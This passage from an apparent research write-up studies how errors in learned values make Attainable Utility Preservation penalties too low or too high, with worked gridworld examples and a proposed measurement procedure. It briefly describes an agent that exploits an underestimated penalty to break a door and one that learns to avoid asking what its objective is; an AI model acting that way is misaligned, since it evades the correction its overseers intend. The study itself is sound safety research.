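With random outcomes, or with a neural network in place of the table, learned values can also be too high. The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target. If several actions are equally good and their estimates contain noise, the maximum tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. For $n$ equally good actions with independent errors drawn uniformly between $-u$ and $u$, one update overestimates the value on average by

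$$\gamma u\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The bias disappears when the best action's value exceeds the second best's by so much that their error ranges don't overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many moves are about equally good. Gridworlds are similar in this respect.

Each update builds on values that are already too high, so the bias accumulates. With five equally good actions, $u = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.996$, one update adds 0.066 to the bias, and if this repeats at every step, the total approaches 16.6. In one experiment, a simulated robot with five actions learned to reach a goal around an obstacle. With the best approximator tested, it failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of network, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

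The same bias appears without an approximator. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows it in ordinary tables when the environment has random outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) then proved that the bias arises whatever the source of the error. If $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero with a mean square of $C > 0$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For five actions with a root-mean-square error of 1, that is at least 0.5.

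They also trained DQN, a Q-learning algorithm that uses a deep neural network, on Atari games with deterministic rules. In the six games they plotted, its value estimates ended up well above the returns the trained agent collected. This is strong evidence that DQN overestimated the returns of its trained policy. But attainable utility is the return of the best possible policy, so an estimate could exceed the trained agent's returns and still be below attainable utility. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive and notes that it can persist through training.

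van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a uniform overestimate might do no harm, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In AUP it does do harm. An extra 16.6 on every value of 125 leaves the differences unchanged but raises SCALE by 13%, which makes every scaled penalty about 12% too low.

Uneven overestimates can instead raise the penalty. If we ignore discounting, noise between $-u$ and $u$ raises the apparent value of a hall with three equally good exits by $u/2$ on average, and that of a hall with two by $u/3$. Places with many similar options therefore look better than they are, and the unscaled penalty for opening or closing such an option tends to be too high. The direction of the net error depends on whether this effect outweighs that of the overestimated SCALE.

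The usual remedy, double Q-learning, trains two tables on separate experiences. One selects the best next action and the other supplies its value, so an overestimate in the first doesn't carry over into the target. But van Hasselt proves that this estimate of the maximum is too low on average whenever the selecting table might pick an inferior action. For an AUP agent, the method replaces an upward bias with a smaller downward one, and the effect on the penalty still depends on the difference between the two branches.

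### States the learner confuses

An approximator can also fail to distinguish two states. If it treats the boards after the action and after the no-op as the same, and neither move brings an immediate reward, the learned change is zero. The penalty is then too low whenever the true change isn't zero. For example, a network that doesn't distinguish a locked door from an open one gives no penalty for unlocking it. If the network instead confuses the board after the action with an unrelated board, the penalty can be too high or too low.

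A more complicated failure occurs when the approximator can represent each good choice separately but not all of them together. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), call this delusional bias. The maximum in each update assumes that the agent can take the best action in the next state, even if no single setting of the approximator's parameters would let it take all of these best actions.

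Their smallest example has four states in a row. In the first state, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 0.3 and leads to the last state with probability 0.1. Action $a_2$ moves to the next state, and taking it in the last state gives a reward of 2. With no discounting, always taking $a_2$ is worth 2, but their two-parameter approximator can't represent that policy. The best policy it can represent is worth 0.5, and Q-learning converges to one worth 0.3.

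The reported parameters give $a_2$ a value of about −0.19 in the first state, where its exact value is 2, and $a_1$ a value of 0.28, where its exact value is 0.5. If $a_1$ were the no-op, the exact penalty for $a_2$ would be 1.5 and the learned one about 0.47. The learned penalty would be much too low, and a large gain would look like a loss. More data would not help, because the approximator still could not represent the policy. The order of the data does matter. If training runs through batches from the last state back to the first, the estimate for $a_2$ rises to the value of that policy.

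### Separating the sources of error

All these sources can act at once in a trained network, but small environments let researchers separate them. Fu and colleagues did this for task rewards in their eight domains: four gridworlds, a chain of states called Cliffwalk, two discretised control problems and a random graph with 256 states. They first computed every update exactly at every state, so only the network could introduce errors. They then replaced the exact updates with sampled ones, and finally added a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which made the algorithm resemble DQN.

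Divergence was rare, occurring in 0.9% of the experiments with function approximation. Network size mattered more. Small networks fell well short of the best solution they could represent, even with exact updates. Limited sampling caused overfitting, which more data reduced, but large networks still did best overall because the errors from small networks were worse than the overfitting.

The evidence on coverage is mixed. When the network saw every state and only the weights differed, broad weightings gave the best returns. With sampled data and a network with two layers of 16 units, uniform weighting scored 0.19 on a scale where the optimal policy scores 1, compared with 0.18 for no reweighting and 0.45 for weighting by the current policy's visits. Broad coverage therefore seems to help mainly when the data contain the relevant transitions.

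We can learn a lot from these results about the size of value errors, but little about whether learned penalties are too large or too small. Fu and colleagues reported the largest absolute error, which has no sign, and left overestimation bias for later study. A similar experiment for AUP would have to record the signed error for the action and for the no-op separately.

### Why Bellman error is a poor substitute

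Exact values are often unavailable, and it is tempting to check a learned table against itself instead. The Bellman error is the difference between an entry and its own update target, averaged over possible next states, and it can be estimated without solving the environment. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why it is a poor guide to value error. For a fixed policy, if $e$ is the value error,

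$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = e(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a')\big]$$

Value errors with the same sign largely cancel in the Bellman error. At $\gamma = 0.996$, a table whose entries are all 50 too low has an absolute Bellman error of only 0.2, although its scaled penalties could be 67% too high. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that at $\gamma = 0.99$, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

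A second problem is that if the data omit a relevant transition, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on the remaining data. In the hall with the unexplored third exit, the table can agree with every transition the agent has experienced, giving a measured Bellman error of zero, even though the AUP penalty for pressing the button is missing entirely.

Their experiments on simulated robots show that Bellman error can be a very misleading guide to value error. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, a method that minimises Bellman error directly reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its value error was 0.63 relative to the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits the values to their update targets, had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 0.10.

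Bellman error did track value error closely when the comparison stayed within one algorithm and the data came from the policy being evaluated. This exception doesn't apply to AUP, because the agent gathers its data while exploring or pursuing its task, whereas the auxiliary values measure what it could attain by pursuing other goals.

### What convergence guarantees

The lemma behind the worst-case bound in Turner and colleagues' convergence proof also gives a sufficient accuracy for the auxiliary values. Every unscaled penalty is within $\epsilon$ of its limit if each of the $|\mathcal{R}|$ auxiliary Q-functions is within $\epsilon/(2|\mathcal{R}|)$ of its own limit for every state and action.

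With thirty auxiliary rewards and exact values around 125, SCALE is about 3,750. If the scaled penalty must stay within 0.01 of its exact value, the unscaled penalty can be off by 37.5, ignoring the error in SCALE itself. The lemma then requires every auxiliary value to be accurate to within 0.625, or half a percent. This is the worst case, and a much less accurate table can be good enough if its errors are shared. The requirement is stricter where SCALE is small, because the next step of the proof allows an error roughly proportional to the square of the smallest SCALE.

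The proof doesn't give the number of episodes Q-learning needs to reach that accuracy. It also requires learning rates that shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. The default $\alpha = 1$ in Turner and colleagues' experiments doesn't satisfy the second condition. This is harmless when every move has a fixed outcome, but for the action whose reward is either 10 or 0, the entry would keep jumping between those two numbers instead of settling at 5. Van Hasselt notes that convergence can take exponentially many experiences if the learning rates are badly chosen, even when they meet both conditions.

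## How is a comparison along the agent's own path carried out?

The convergence proofs do not show how large the errors are after a finite training run, so a researcher has to measure them along the agent's own path. The researcher gives two agents the same task and the same penalty weight. The learned-penalty agent plans using the penalty computed from learned values, and the exact-penalty agent plans using the exact penalty. The researcher then compares the two penalties at each step of either path, and can do this by hand in a world with five states.

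### A shortcut that breaks a door

An agent starts at S and has to reach a goal. At S it can wait, take a shortcut that breaks a door and leads straight to the goal, take a detour through state B, or go to state X. At B it can wait, go on to the goal, or go to X. The goal counts as two states, one with the door intact and one with it broken, because the door affects what the agent could do afterwards. Reaching the goal brings a task reward of 1 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.67.

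The only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step spent in X, where the agent can stay forever. X is one step from every other state while the door is intact and unreachable once the door is broken. The auxiliary calculation continues past the goal, so it includes what the agent could still do from there. The attainable utility is therefore $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ at X, $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at S, at B and at the goal with the door intact, and 0 at the goal with the door broken.

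Waiting at S leaves the agent at S one step later, which is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. With a single auxiliary reward, this is also SCALE. The detour leads to B, which is worth as much as S, so its penalty is 0. The shortcut reduces the attainable utility from 8.1 to 0, so its scaled penalty is 1. An agent that faces the exact penalty compares

$$\text{shortcut: } 1 - 0.67 \times 1 = 0.33 \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 0.9 \times 1 = 0.90$$

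and takes the detour.

Now suppose that the learner barely distinguishes the two goal states, valuing the broken-door state at 8.5 instead of 0, and that every other value is exact. The shortcut then appears to leave an attainable utility of $0.9 \times 8.5 = 7.65$, and its scaled penalty falls to $(8.1 - 7.65)/8.1 = 0.056$. The shortcut's apparent return is $1 - 0.67 \times 0.056 = 0.963$, which is more than 0.90, so the learned-penalty agent breaks the door.

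| State | Action | Exact attainable utility | Exact scaled penalty | Learned scaled penalty | Penalty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Wait | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 0.056 | −0.944 |
| S | Detour | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | Go to X | 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| B | Wait | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Go to the goal | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Go to X | 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |

The mean penalty gap is −0.13 over these seven actions and −0.94 on the agent's path, which consists of the shortcut alone.

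If the mistaken value is $v$, the agent switches to the shortcut when

$$1 - 0.67 \times \frac{8.1 - 0.9v}{8.1} > 0.90,$$

which means once $v$ exceeds about 7.66. Any value from there up to 10, the most this auxiliary reward can yield, leads to the same choice. The effect of the error is therefore very uneven. An error of 7.6 changes nothing, and an error of 7.7 breaks the door. A researcher who knows only the size of the value error can't tell which of these will happen without working out what the agent would do.

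The result also depends on exactly what the learner confuses and on how the goal is treated. If the learner merged the two goal states completely, the last step of the detour would carry the same penalty as the shortcut. The agent would then take the shortcut whatever value the goal states shared, because it arrives one step sooner. If attainable utility dropped to zero at the goal, as in the 2019 gridworlds, both routes would incur the full penalty on arrival, and even the exact-penalty agent would take the shortcut, which scores 0.33 against the detour's 0.297.

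### The procedure

The following procedure is a proposal rather than an established protocol, although earlier studies have used most of its parts.

1. Choose the environment, the start state, the discount factor, the auxiliary rewards and $\lambda$, and keep them the same for both agents.
2. Solve the environment exactly for each auxiliary reward, and compute the exact scaled penalty of every action in every state.
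3. Train a learner on the same auxiliary rewards and save its values at regular intervals.
4. Compute the scaled penalties from one saved set of values and find the best policy under them with an exact solver. Use the same solver to find the best policy under the exact penalties.
5. Compute the visit distribution of each policy, which is how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state.
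6. For every action that either policy takes, record the signed value errors of the action and of the no-op, the learned and exact SCALE, and the penalty gap.
7. Repeat with other random seeds for the learner and with other draws of auxiliary rewards.

The first step, using the same settings for both methods, is hard to keep to when one of them needs different settings to work at all. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave gridworld agents an auxiliary reward for staying able to carry out possible later tasks, computed either exactly or with a neural network. In a room where a vase stands on the shortest path, the exact agents never broke the vase, while the network agents had 0.12 side effects per episode on average. Errors in the network's values may have contributed to this difference, but so may two differences in settings.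 The exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and the network agents 0.95. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned the weight of the auxiliary reward separately, requiring full task reward from the exact agents but only 90% of it from the network agents. The study counted side effects and did not record value errors at each step, so its results can't separate these causes.

The fourth step calls for an exact solver because an agent trained by trial and error can misbehave either because the penalty is wrong or because the agent failed to find the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool with a 5 × 5 grid, in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and falling into a pit normally gives −10. When the pit's reward is changed to 5, the Q-learner ends in a pit in all ten runs, although value iteration shows that heading for the goal is worth 6.38 from the start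 and heading for a pit only about 4.0. When the pit's reward is 20, the learner also ends in a pit, but heading there is now the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* reports that the case with 5 was first misread as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward. In the door example, a Q-learner might likewise break the door because it had never tried the detour. Using an exact solver to find both policies rules out that explanation.

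For the fifth step, the visit distribution has a standard definition, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, call the occupancy measure:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The expected return of a policy is the sum of $\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The detour has a weight of 1 on the move from S to B and a weight of 0.9 on the move from B to the goal, which gives the task return of 0.9. Where outcomes are fixed, a program only has to follow the path. Where they are random, the total weight $d(s)$ of each state solves a system of linear equations,

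$$d(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of starting in each state, and $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ is $d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. Running episodes and counting visits would give roughly the same numbers, but with sampling noise added to the errors that the researcher is trying to measure.

The last step involves two kinds of chance. One comes from the learner's exploration and the other from the choice of auxiliary rewards. With $D$ draws of auxiliary rewards and $K$ seeds for each draw, the variance of the average result is

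$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_K^2}{DK}$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation between draws and $\sigma_K$ the standard deviation between seeds for the same draw. Suppose that both are 0.2 and there is time for 100 runs. Ten draws with ten seeds each give a standard error of 0.066, and fifty draws with two seeds each give 0.035. More draws are the better use of the time, but each draw needs at least two seeds, or the two kinds of variation can't be told apart. Turner and colleagues drew new auxiliary rewards for every trial, so the spread across their 50 trials mixes the two.

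### What to measure

Write $g(s,a)$ for the penalty gap, the learned scaled penalty minus the exact one. The uniform mean gap is the plain average of $g$ over all actions in all states where the task is still running. The trajectory gap weights it by the visits of a policy:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, g(s,a)$$

The worst gap on the path is the most negative $g$ among the actions that the policy takes. The share of steps undercharged is the part of the total visit weight that falls on actions with a negative gap. Two returns complete the set. The task return ignores penalties altogether, and the return under the exact penalty scores each agent by what it should have been charged. In the door example these come to:

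| Measure | Learned-penalty agent | Exact-penalty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mean gap | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Trajectory gap | −0.94 | 0 |
| Worst gap on the path | −0.94 | 0 |
| Share of steps undercharged | 100% | 0% |
| Task return | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Return under the exact penalty | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The uniform mean gap is a property of the table, so it is the same for both agents, and it can mislead in either direction. In the door example, it makes the table look much better than it is for the agent that uses it. In Jueng's grid, a uniform average would make the table look worse than it is along the agent's path, because the errors left after 50,000 episodes lay far from the start, in states the agent rarely visited. However, those errors were in values for the agent's own task. Experience from pursuing that task is less likely to correct auxiliary values, which depend on what the agent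 could do elsewhere.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that averages can mislead in the same way for learned rewards. A reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy that performs far worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation moves the agent away from the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good policy. In a table with thousands of entries, one bad entry barely changes the average, so the error may need to be very low for this guarantee to hold.

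The trajectory gap gives weight to the steps the agent actually takes, but because it is a sum, steps penalized too much can cancel steps penalized too little. It also grows with the length of the path. At $\gamma = 0.996$, a gap of −0.01 at every step of an endless task adds up to −2.5, which looks worse than the −0.94 for a broken door. Dividing by the total visit weight gives a per-step average that doesn't grow with path length, but the average can hide a single serious step among many harmless ones.

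The worst gap would reveal that step, but it doesn't reflect how often the step occurs, and it becomes more negative by chance on longer paths. The share of steps with a negative gap counts −0.001 the same as −0.94, so it needs a threshold that the researcher fixes in advance.

Task return is the worst measure of harm here. The agent that breaks the door scores 1.00 and the one that spares it scores 0.90, so a researcher who looked only at task return would prefer the learned penalty. The return under the exact penalty comes closest to measuring the harm, and in the example the learned-penalty agent loses 0.57 by that measure. But this loss is relative to the AUP formula, which has its own faults, such as the low one-step penalty for disabling an off-switch. It also doesn't show which entry caused the loss, so the gaps at individual steps are still needed.

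Ties between paths can make a harmless result look harmful. An empty 5 × 5 grid has 70 shortest paths from one corner to the opposite one. If the exact penalties along them are equal, the exact-penalty agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The learned penalties will rarely be exactly equal, so the learned-penalty agent takes the path with the lowest learned penalty. Its trajectory gap is then likely to be negative, even though its path is no worse than the others. Jueng handles a similar problem by counting a learned action as correct if it is any of the optimal actions, not only the one the solver listed first. The AUP comparison can handle ties by using the return under the exact penalty, which is the same for all tied paths.

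A simple identity connects the measures. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of a policy under the exact penalty and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return under the learned one. The two differ only in the penalties, so

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) - \lambda\, G(\pi)$$

For the shortcut this gives $0.33 + 0.67 \times 0.944 = 0.963$, the same value as before. Comparing the two values is a useful check on the program, since a mismatch means the penalties, visits or returns are wrong.

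The identity also limits the harm. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned-penalty agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the exact-penalty agent's. Because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned penalty, $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is at least $\hat J(\pi^*)$. Substituting the identity on both sides and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big[G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi)\big]$$

In the example, the loss is 0.57 and the bound is 0.63. The bound implies that the learned-penalty agent can do worse only if the table underestimates the penalty on that agent's path by more than on the other agent's path. If the table underestimates both by the same amount, there is no loss, however large that amount is. So the researcher should compute the trajectory gap for both policies. The bound assumes that $\hat\pi$ is fully optimised, which is another reason to use a solver.

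### Frozen and updated estimates

So far the learned values have stayed fixed while the agent used them to plan. A frozen table gives each action in each state a fixed penalty, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and a solver can find a best policy for it. Such a run shows what a capable optimiser does with a given set of errors. Testing whether those errors would persist if the agent kept learning requires separate runs in which the table continues to change.

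The 2019 experiments included both arrangements. Turner and colleagues' model-free agent learned its auxiliary values and its penalised policy together. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then followed its current policy for another 2,000, exploring with probability 0.2 at each step. Their planning agents reused the auxiliary values the model-free agent had learned. But most of them also compared longer periods of inaction, so differences in behaviour between the two kinds of agent don't isolate the effect of freezing the auxiliary values.

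In the door example, the outcome of continued learning depends on what happens after the agent reaches the goal. If the episode and auxiliary learning both stop there, the agent never acts in the broken-door state. Nothing then corrects the value of 8.5, so the agent breaks the door in every episode.

Suppose instead that learning continues for one more step after the agent reaches the goal, where its only move is to stay put, and that the learning rate is 1. The learner's table has one entry for the broken-door state, initially 8.5, and one for taking the shortcut at S, initially 7.65. Between episodes, the agent computes an exact plan using its current table.

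- In the first episode the agent takes the shortcut. The shortcut's entry stays at $0.9 \times 8.5 = 7.65$, and the extra step then lowers the broken-door entry to 7.65.
- In the second episode the penalty for the shortcut hasn't changed, so the agent takes it again. This time its entry falls to $0.9 \times 7.65 = 6.885$.
- In the third episode the scaled penalty for the shortcut is 0.15 and its apparent return is 0.8995. This is just below 0.90, so the agent takes the detour, and it keeps doing so from then on.

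The agent breaks the door twice and then stops. In a frozen run from the same starting table, it would break the door every time, so a researcher who had only that run would overestimate how long the problem lasts. The updated agent still underestimates the penalty for the shortcut. The exact penalty is 1, but the learned one stays at 0.15 because the agent no longer takes the shortcut. If the detour became one step longer, the detour's return would drop to 0.81 and the agent would go back to breaking the door.

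A learning agent can also have a reason to avoid finding out what its objective is. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their objective while pursuing it. In one of their gridworlds, the agent can collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. It can ask either parent which career is right, and both would say medicine. Until it asks, the rules give each career a probability of one half. The agent learns to go straight for the money without asking. It values this at $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, but the correct reward is −0.1.

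Armstrong and colleagues included the agent's current belief in its state, so Q-learning could learn that asking a parent lowers the expected payoff. An ordinary AUP learner doesn't treat its own auxiliary table as part of the state, so it has no direct incentive of this kind to keep the table wrong. It can still settle into a routine that never produces the experience that would correct the table, as happens in the first version of the door example. If a designer let an agent predict how its penalties would change with experience, the agent might gain that incentive, and frozen runs could not detect it.

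### Recording gaps during training

The updated run also shows why the final table isn't enough. From the third episode on, the agent takes the detour, where every gap is zero. A log made only at the end would contain a trajectory gap of 0 and no undercharged steps, even though the agent had broken the door twice. In a gridworld the door is repaired when the next episode begins, but the damage might be permanent if an agent learns while it is in use.

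The reverse can also happen, because an agent early in training may optimise too poorly to find an under-penalised action and discover it only later. Karwowski and colleagues optimised imperfect rewards at many strengths and found that in about a fifth of their experiments the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. In such cases, a single measurement could be taken before or after the peak.

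Frequent logging takes little computation or storage, because the exact solution doesn't change during training and needs to be computed only once. For the one-crate board, with 870 arrangements and five actions, thirty auxiliary tables hold 130,500 numbers, or about one megabyte. Saving them every 100 episodes in a run of 6,000 episodes takes about 60 megabytes. The visit distributions of two policies are worth computing at each save. The first is the policy the learner is following, including its random exploration, and its distribution shows what the agent did at the time. The second is the best policy under the saved penalties, and its distribution shows what a better optimiser could have done with the same errors.

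When the trajectory gap shrinks between two saves, either the table has improved or the agent has moved to a different path. Fu and colleagues faced a similar question about the training loss and measured how much it changed when they kept the Q-function fixed and replaced the old visit distribution with the new one. The same idea splits the change in the trajectory gap into two parts:

$$G_{t+1} - G_t = \sum_{s,a}\big(\eta_{t+1} - \eta_t\big)\,g_t \;+\; \sum_{s,a}\eta_{t+1}\,\big(g_{t+1} - g_t\big)$$

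The first sum is the effect of changing the path while keeping the old table, and the second is the effect of then changing the table on the new path. In the door example, the trajectory gap goes from −0.94 in a save made before the second episode to 0 in one made after it. The first sum is 0.94 and the second is 0, so all of the apparent improvement comes from the agent taking a different path. The gap at the shortcut has moved only from −0.94 to −0.85.

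## How can one tell whether the agent seeks out underestimates?

In the door example, the learned-penalty agent takes the only action whose penalty its table underestimates. This could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the penalties on its path are too low, that optimisation led it to an error it would not otherwise have reached, or that it gave up part of its task to reach that error.

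A negative trajectory gap shows only that the table underestimates the total penalty along the path, which can happen because the table underestimates penalties everywhere. For example, if the table's only error is a SCALE that is too high in every state, any path that carries a penalty has a negative trajectory gap. To show that optimisation selects underestimates, a researcher has to compare the agent with one that faces the exact penalty. To show a sacrifice, the researcher also has to compare the two agents' task returns.

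In the door example, the agent chooses an underestimated action but gives up no task reward, because the shortcut earns more than the detour. When a goal has two entrances, the agent can give up task reward to reach an underestimated action. Suppose the exact scaled penalty for entering is 0.8 at either entrance, but the table's estimate is 0.4 for a side entrance four steps further away. The agent walks to the side entrance, for reasons explained below.

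| Case | Trajectory gap, learned-penalty agent | Trajectory gap, exact-penalty agent | Task return, learned-penalty agent | Task return, exact-penalty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entrance, SCALE 25% too high | −0.16 | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut that breaks the door | −0.94 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Side entrance, penalty 0.4 too low | −0.26 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

To tell whether an underestimate attracted the agent, the researcher can correct the table's entry for the side entrance and solve again. If the agent returns to the front entrance, the underestimate caused the detour. A lower task return doesn't prove this, because the agent would also take the longer route if the table overestimated the penalty on the short one.

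Value iteration produces the walk to the side entrance just by comparing sums, without access to the exact penalty, so none of this implies that the agent aims to exploit errors in the learned penalty. If two routes have the same task reward and learned penalty, the solver ranks them equally, even if the penalty is correct on one and too low on the other. An agent that aimed to exploit errors would need some way to tell the two routes apart.

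Research on constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must keep some cost below a limit, shows how easy it is to confuse general underestimation with an agent's selection of underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the costs that two algorithms predicted with the average costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, and found that the predictions were consistently too low during training. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation in another algorithm, measured over 100 episodes. Both papers attribute the underestimation to policy updates that minimise a noisy cost estimate, which would select underestimates. This explanation is plausible, but comparing predicted with actual costs can't distinguish it from a network that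 predicts low costs everywhere.

Gao and colleagues also added an artificial cost near unsafe states that the agent had already visited, and the agent then violated its limits less often. This also fits the selection account, but the extra cost would probably have deterred the agent even if the original predictions had been right.

### The sign follows from the arithmetic

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how the option with the best estimate turns out, on average, to be worse than its estimate. The earlier example with ten equally good actions is a special case of this effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the general result in two steps. The application of this standard argument to AUP below is new, and it uses whole policies in place of single options.

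As before, $J$ is a policy's return under the exact penalty and $\hat J$ its return under the learned one, while $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ are the best policies under each. Then

$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because no policy beats $\pi^*$ under the exact penalty, and the second because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ under the learned one. The two returns of a policy differ by $\lambda$ times its trajectory gap, so the left side is $-\lambda G(\hat\pi)$ and the right side is $-\lambda G(\pi^*)$. For any positive $\lambda$,

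$$G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; G(\pi^*)$$

The learned-penalty agent's trajectory gap is therefore never higher than the exact-penalty agent's. The chain also gives the earlier bound on the loss, because the loss is the left expression minus the middle one. In the door example, the three expressions are 0.633, 0.063 and 0.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments after randomised experiments, distinguishes the first two of these quantities: the chosen option's estimate minus its own true value, and the best estimate minus the best true value. They differ greatly in the door example. The learned-penalty agent's planned return of 0.963 is only 0.063 above the best exact return of 0.90, so comparing those two numbers makes the table look nearly right, but the agent earns only 0.33 under the exact penalty.

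The inequality requires the learned values to stay fixed and both policies to be optimal, with the same task, start, discount factor and $\lambda$. If the solver leaves $\hat\pi$ short of the best learned return by $\varepsilon$, the inequality weakens to

$$G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; G(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}$$

and the loss bound also grows by $\varepsilon$. At $\lambda = 0.67$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the slack is about 0.015. It would be 1 at $\lambda = 0.01$, so experiments with small penalty weights need an accurate solver. If the exact-penalty policy also falls short, its shortfall adds to the slack. For an agent that keeps changing its table as it acts, the inequality guarantees nothing.

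The inequality holds for any errors, including random ones, so a lower trajectory gap for the learned-penalty agent is not an experimental finding. If a program computes a gap for this agent that is higher by more than the slack, the program has a bug. The only empirical question is the size of the difference, which is exactly zero only when each agent's policy is also optimal for the other agent.

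The guarantee covers only the difference, not the learned-penalty agent's own gap. If the gaps average zero over many training runs, so does the exact-penalty agent's trajectory gap, because its path doesn't depend on the table. The learned-penalty agent's trajectory gap then averages zero or less. But noise inflates the penalties for harmless actions, so both trajectory gaps may well be positive.

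An agent can do damage even when no penalty on its path is underestimated. This would happen in the door example if the learner had the right value for the broken-door state but had hardly explored state B, and its entry for the detour was 1 instead of 8.1. The detour's scaled penalty would rise from 0 to 0.88 and its apparent return would fall to 0.31. The agent would then break the door, which returns 0.33 under the correct penalty. Its trajectory gap would be zero and the exact-penalty agent's would be +0.88, so a researcher who looked only for negative gaps would find nothing wrong.

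Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, offers a close parallel. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) split the loss of a learned policy into the estimation error along its own path, the error along the best policy's path, and a term for imperfect optimisation. They call the first part spurious correlation, because an action that the data barely cover can look good by chance. They remove this part by subtracting a measure of uncertainty from each estimated value.

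The equivalent for AUP is to raise the learned penalties until none is too low. Every gap is then zero or positive, so the loss is at most $\lambda G(\pi^*)$, which depends only on how much the table overestimates penalties on the exact-penalty agent's path. However, the agent may leave its task unfinished because the table gives harmless steps high penalties.

### Unpenalised and random agents

An agent with no penalty is a poor control because it lacks the exact penalty as well as the errors. In the door example, it takes the shortcut because the shortcut earns more task reward. Its trajectory gap is −0.94, the same as the learned-penalty agent's, so comparing the two would make the error appear to have no effect, even though the learned-penalty agent breaks the door only because of the error.

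This control can also indicate selection where there is none. If the learned penalties are slightly too low on the detour and correct on the shortcut, a penalized agent takes the detour whether it uses the learned or the exact penalties. Its trajectory gap is negative and the unpenalized agent's is zero, but the errors haven't changed either agent's path.

A random agent is no better. If it chooses uniformly among the four actions at S, it sometimes takes the shortcut, and its trajectory gap is about −0.30. This gap depends on how often the agent takes the shortcut, so adding another harmless action would change it. Only the exact-penalty agent has the same task and the same reason to avoid side effects.

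### How large a gap to expect from chance

Suppose that $k$ actions bring the same task reward and have the same exact penalty, and that their learned penalties have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent takes the action with the lowest error. On average that error is $-m_k\sigma$, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws:

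$$m_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula. Smith and Winkler list an expected maximum of 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten. For a hundred, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an expected distance of 5.015 between the highest and lowest draws, so by symmetry the expected maximum is half of this, 2.51.

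| Equally good actions | Average penalty gap of the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56σ |
| 10 | −1.54σ |
| 100 | −2.51σ |

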